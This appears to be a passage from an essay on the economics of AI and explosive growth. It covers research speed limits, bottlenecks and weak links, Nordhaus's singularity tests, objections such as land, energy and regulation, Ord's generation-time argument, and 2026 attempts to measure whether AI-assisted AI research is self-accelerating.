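Research may have a speed limit. If each experiment depends on the results of the one before, additional researchers soon have little to do, and λ is close to 0. Bloom and his co-authors' figures can't rule this out, because they give only the ratio of λ to β, not whether both are high or both are low. Then an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise growth only to the rate this limit allows. The limit might be higher for machines than for people, but nobody knows by how much.

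The other explanation is that each invention is profitable for less time when inventions come faster. A firm that invents a better process earns money from it only until a rival invents an even better one, so if inventions came faster and faster, firms would eventually find them not worth investing in. In a model that Trammell and Korinek cite, automating part of the research process even slows growth. This explanation is less convincing for a technology with large public funding, or for a company that uses its own inventions to make the next ones.

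Neither explanation affects the argument from machines that build machines, which needs only steady technical progress. If either is right, AI could still raise growth a great deal by replacing workers in production, but not by restoring the loop that critics say has broken.

### How AI workers differ from extra people

The comparison with population growth understates how quickly AI labour could expand. Even with plenty of land and food, human populations have grown by only about 2.5% a year, and a new researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. The stock of AI chips has been growing by about 130% a year, and anyone with the chips can copy a trained model onto them almost instantly.

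AI labour also gets cheaper as chips and software improve, while the cost of feeding a person hardly changes. The same spending therefore buys more AI research every year. If AI labour stayed at the same price, the economy could add researchers only as fast as output grew.

Copies of one AI system may be better or worse at research than a growing number of people. As more people go into research, the average ability of researchers probably falls. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, whom Trammell and Korinek cite, estimate that without this effect the returns ratio for the whole economy would be about 0.6 instead of 0.33. Firms could avoid this decline in ability by copying only the best model. They could also make an AI system larger instead of running more copies, and it can consider more combinations of ideas at once than a human brain can. But identical copies may have the same ideas, which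 would lower λ, whereas Kremer's inventors were different people facing different problems.

Those inventors were also farmers and learned from farming. Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may need information that only economic activity can provide, such as how a machine performs in a thousand different factories. If so, AI researchers would run short of new information unless the rest of the economy grew too. The software loop would be much weaker, and output would again limit the speed of research, as it did when population depended on food output.

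The most important difference is how output leads to more researchers. In Malthus's theory, nobody had to decide to increase research. Parents who had more food had more surviving children, and some of those children had ideas. AI workers don't consume the gains from their ideas, so more of the output is available to reinvest, but their owners have to choose to reinvest it. As owners become richer, they might choose to build fewer AI workers, just as families in the late nineteenth century had fewer children as they became richer. If they did, the new loop would break in the same way as the old one.

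Trammell and Korinek consider something close to this in an economy where machines can replace workers and keep improving, so the return on investment rises without limit. They find that, under standard assumptions about how people trade consumption now for consumption later, saving can't fall fast enough to stop superexponential growth. It could do so only if people became less and less willing to make that trade as they grew richer. That may sound unlikely, but in 1800 it would also have been reasonable to assume that richer families would have more children, and births fell instead. So far, though, saving has not fallen as births did. Rich countries still invest roughly a fifth of their output, although their incomes have risen more than tenfold since 1870.

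## What could keep a restored link from speeding up growth?

A restored loop could still fail to speed up growth, because production and research both include steps that AI may not be able to make faster, which economists call bottlenecks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that bottlenecks largely explain why economists expect so much less from AI than the people who build it.

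### One slow task in ten

Suppose it takes 100 hours of work to make something, and machines can speed up 90 of those hours but not the other 10. A tenfold speed-up of the 90 hours cuts the total to 19 hours, which raises output 5.3-fold. A hundredfold speed-up raises it 9.2-fold. Even if the 90 hours shrink to nothing, each item still takes 10 hours, so output cannot rise more than tenfold.

A bottleneck that limited output to a tenfold rise would still allow a burst of explosive growth before ending it. At 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, output takes almost nine years to rise tenfold.

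This example assumes that every item needs the slow task in the same proportion. In practice, people can often use less of whatever is scarce. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is 0 when proportions are fixed and rises as substitution gets easier. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, derive the largest possible gain when AI takes over everything except a share f of tasks, in a review of the arguments for and against explosive growth. In terms of σ, the result from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, is:

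largest gain in output = (1 / f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that AI cannot do | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold | about 22,000-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold | about 2,200-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold | about 100-fold |

With σ at 0.5 and f at 10%, the hundredfold gain is the product of two tenfold gains, one from everyone moving to the tasks that AI can't do and one from using less of those tasks for each unit of output. If σ is 1 or higher, the gain has no limit.

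Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in the United States. They conclude that partial automation could bring explosive growth unless the gain took much longer than a decade to arrive. For instance, a hundredfold rise in output over 50 years is growth of less than 10% a year.

They admit that the formula is generous to AI, because it assumes an unlimited supply of AI labour for every automated task. If AI could supply only nine times as much labour as people now do, output would rise at most tenfold even with full automation. They also have no good evidence about f, which should include any task that AI could do but people could do more cheaply.

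The same formula shows why one very successful technology may barely affect the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 4%, even after all the programmers had moved to other work.

### Weak links

In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, growth stays steady through a century of automation. The model relies on the economist William Baumol's observation that when some industries improve quickly, the slow ones become relatively expensive and take up more of people's spending. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, summarises the result as growth held back by whatever is hard to improve. Growth could still become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

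Charles Jones has since argued that such "weak links" will delay the gains from AI. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that growth accelerates only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that weak links could make AI more dangerous, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one of them.

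To estimate the delay, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, first estimated how much automation contributed to past growth in the United States. Firms switch a task from people to machines when the costs become equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as machines keep getting better at the task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, TFP growth between then and 2023 would have been 87% lower.

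They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy since 1950, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes every industry improve as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links.

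These results depend on Jones and Tonetti asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call heroic. The paper is also preliminary, and they warn on its first page that the numbers may change.

Growth in the computer-industry scenario is fast by normal standards, at 13% in 2040 according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Both accept the weak-links argument, and they disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks.

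Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if firms automated the same number of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast near the end. When tasks depend on one another, the last ones to be automated are worth the most because they hold back all the rest. Jones and Tonetti's simulations are compatible with this argument.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked how economic statistics would show that an explosion in growth was approaching. His model divides inputs into information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production and growth accelerates.

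In his example, information technology improves by 10% a year, the elasticity is 1.25 and the number of workers stays the same. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, yet by year 80 their wages are rising by 200% a year.

Using US data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, Nordhaus found that people spent a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices fell fastest. This slows growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests on production, counting growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

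| What should happen if a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, so ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | No |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, weakly; it would reach 80% around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Yes, but the singularity would be more than 100 years away |
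| Hidden gains from information technology appearing as faster productivity growth in other industries | No |

Two of the results now look even less favourable to a singularity. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is around 0.4 to 0.5, well below 1. TFP growth has not clearly picked up since Nordhaus wrote.

The evidence on information capital has probably moved the other way. Nordhaus projected its share forward at the average pace of 1960–2012, and found that computers were a falling part of the capital stock in the most recent years. Since then, AI has led to a rapid buildup of computing capacity, which by one estimate has been doubling every seven months. That should shorten the wait of more than a century that he projected, but by how much depends on how long the buildup continues.

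The tests are better at showing that an explosion has not started than at ruling one out. Economists measured the elasticity between machines and workers for the tasks machines could do at the time, and advanced AI might do different ones. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this elasticity also changes when firms can automate more tasks. If growth stays steady until automation is nearly complete, as Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest, Nordhaus's productivity test would show no sign of an explosion until quite late.

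### Land, energy, investment and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, assuming that AI becomes able to do most or all human work. They judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth by itself.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely | The gains are too large for lasting worldwide restraint |
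| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | There is room for about a hundredfold expansion |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
| People cannot make AI do what they want | Unlikely | It would have to block a large share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Agencies would adapt to such a large change |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | More AI workers would be enough by themselves |
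| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely | This covers perhaps 5–10% of tasks |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets limits | Very unlikely | Those limits are still far away |

If each of the five "unlikely" obstacles had an independent 15% chance of blocking explosive growth, there would be a 56% chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are not independent, because very capable AI would help with all of them. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work, and that an estimate below 20% would be unreasonably low.

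They point out that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use. They conclude that even with no gains in efficiency, output could grow about a hundredfold, enough for more than 17 years of growth at 30%. The land figure is optimistic, since people already need much of the unbuilt land for farms and forest. But the economy would not have to use a hundred times as much land to grow a hundredfold, so land and energy seem more likely to stop explosive growth eventually than to keep it from starting.

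They also estimate the chance of an unforeseen obstacle. Since farming began, they say, growth has accelerated about 30-fold and met one such obstacle, when population stopped growing with output. At that rate, there is about a 40% chance of meeting another before growth accelerates a further tenfold. They settle on a much lower figure, partly because the evidence on labour and capital suggests that growth would accelerate at least for a while. If past growth instead accelerated a thousandfold before meeting that obstacle, as it does in Roodman's series, the same method gives 25%. Either way, the end of the old acceleration is evidence that a new one could also end early.

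Investment is a closer call than land or energy. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices, if AI software became as efficient as a human brain. In a model with no technical progress at all, growth then exceeds 30% a year if the economy invests at least a fifth of its output, roughly what rich countries invest now. Other reasonable assumptions change this a lot:

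- If chips and machines wear out at 30% a year, the economy has to invest 40% of its output.
- If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, it has to invest all of it.
- If each AI worker also needs a robot costing $100,000, roughly the price of an industrial welding robot, it has to invest about 83%.

Chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years, which would make an AI worker's computing 16 times cheaper after a decade. Robots would have to get much cheaper too. China's economy grew 10% a year for decades and 15% in a single year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling the 15% to 30%, with AI helping to build the factories, is not far-fetched.

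One argument that regulation may not hold AI back is that AI is more like nuclear weapons, which governments have controlled imperfectly, than nuclear power, which they have restricted more successfully. Countries would have strong military and economic reasons to build AI. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but people smuggled out both.

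That example shows only that it is hard to keep a useful technology from foreigners. It doesn't show whether a country can restrain a technology that its own citizens dislike. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects, according to *The Economist*. AI companies need very large sites for their chips, so they are easier to obstruct than someone smuggling a blueprint.

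None of the nine objections covers experiments, which could hold back the research loop directly. Researchers at AI companies test ideas by training many small or partial models, which takes a great deal of computing power. OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. By another estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing makes up the other two-thirds, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 0.5, an unlimited number of AI researchers with the same computers would raise research effort by only half. If the elasticity were 1 or more, there would be no such limit. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity, but their results were inconclusive.

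### How long each round takes

In the equations for the software loop, improvement is continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers must design and train a model before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that a singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero.

If each round adds the square of the current level, a level that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five rounds, about 3.3 million. It is still finite after any number of rounds, but the matching continuous equation reaches infinity in the time that the first round takes.

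Infinity is possible only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, they all fit into two years. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, a million of them take about 14 years, and the total time grows without limit as more rounds are added.

Ord proves that a singularity requires all the rounds together to take a finite time and the improvements to add up to an unlimited amount. The size of each improvement hardly matters. In one of his examples, each round multiplies the level by an enormous and growing factor, but there is no singularity because the rounds shorten slightly too slowly. In another, each round adds less than the one before, but there is still a singularity because the rounds shorten slightly faster.

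Each round of AI improvement takes some minimum time, just as the length of a pregnancy limits how fast a population can double. Ord says a round might take decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better training method, and seconds for a change to the software around a model. The quick rounds improve only a small part of the system, so the gains from them would soon run out.

If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. The continuous equations allow this only in a narrow range of cases, such as when each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this version because he found infinite knowledge in a finite world hard to explain. Once Ord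 includes a minimum generation time, this kind of growth becomes the normal result of increasing returns.

He expects progress in an explosion to accelerate at first, while AI speeds up each round of improvement from human to machine speed. Progress would then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as the remaining improvements run out.

This weakens forecasts that give a date for a singularity much more than forecasts of explosive growth. Ord notes that AI research running ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers. For the wider economy, a minimum generation time may be a tighter limit, since factories and power stations take years to build.

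His result also means that measurements over a limited period can't show whether a singularity is coming. If an AI system's abilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern would look hyperbolic but need not lead to a singularity.

### How strong is the loop in 2026?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026 by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, is the most direct attempt so far to measure the loop. They ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power. They measure AI ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number.

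In their calculation, gaining one point on the index takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. They assume this requires 15% more research effort, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. So if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, one point leads to the next and progress accelerates by itself.

To see how much a point adds, they compared two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

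Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and both numbers are uncertain. The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and they list several estimates of that rate. The table shows the threshold for each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
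| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The loop is probably still too weak, though this is not certain. With the highest estimate, it would already be strong enough. But the 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that people's work is only part of what goes into research. If the true gain is twofold, each point adds about 4%, which is below every threshold in the table.

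Nearly all the evidence about AI's contribution to AI research comes from the companies that sell it.

| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's own estimate of how much more productive Claude makes them | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about 8 times | Anthropic |
| How often the model made better research decisions than people did | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic |
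| Share of research computing spent on running AI coders | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Technical workers' own estimates of the gain from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, May 2026 |

Even METR's figure relies on workers' own estimates, although METR does not sell the systems. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR study published in 2025, AI made experienced programmers slower, though they thought it had made them faster. Lines of code are also a weak measure of research, because AI makes it easy to write more of them. OpenAI's figure measures how much more computing OpenAI gave to AI coders, not what it gained from them.

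Every measure that covers more than one date is rising. Cunningham and colleagues think each step in AI ability now adds more to research than earlier steps did, as the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 clearly added more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth of effective computing power (computing multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 8%.

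Ord's argument applies to this calculation too. Passing the threshold would show that progress was accelerating at that moment, but the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a spurt could end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, training would still need half as much as before.

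### AI research without faster economic growth

The loop might also speed up AI research without much effect on the rest of the economy. AI learns fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster or proving a theorem. Cunningham and colleagues call skills at such tasks narrow capabilities and think they are more likely to accelerate soon than the broad ones that most work requires. This could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and chemistry while other industries changed slowly. But a very capable narrow system might also find ways to teach AI other kinds of work.

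The spending loop has begun to work inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors fund most of the companies' spending, so the growth of computing power depends on investors' expectations. If computing power keeps growing much faster than the economy, the economy's size must eventually limit it.

US productivity figures since 2019 suggest that AI has had little visible effect on national output so far. Economists' predictions for the next decade are also modest. Daron Acemoglu expected in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points, which would more than double the recent rate of TFP growth but still leave it far from explosive.

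Output statistics probably understate what AI is worth to its users, since people say they would have to be paid far more to give up chatbots than AI companies earn from them. But in a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.
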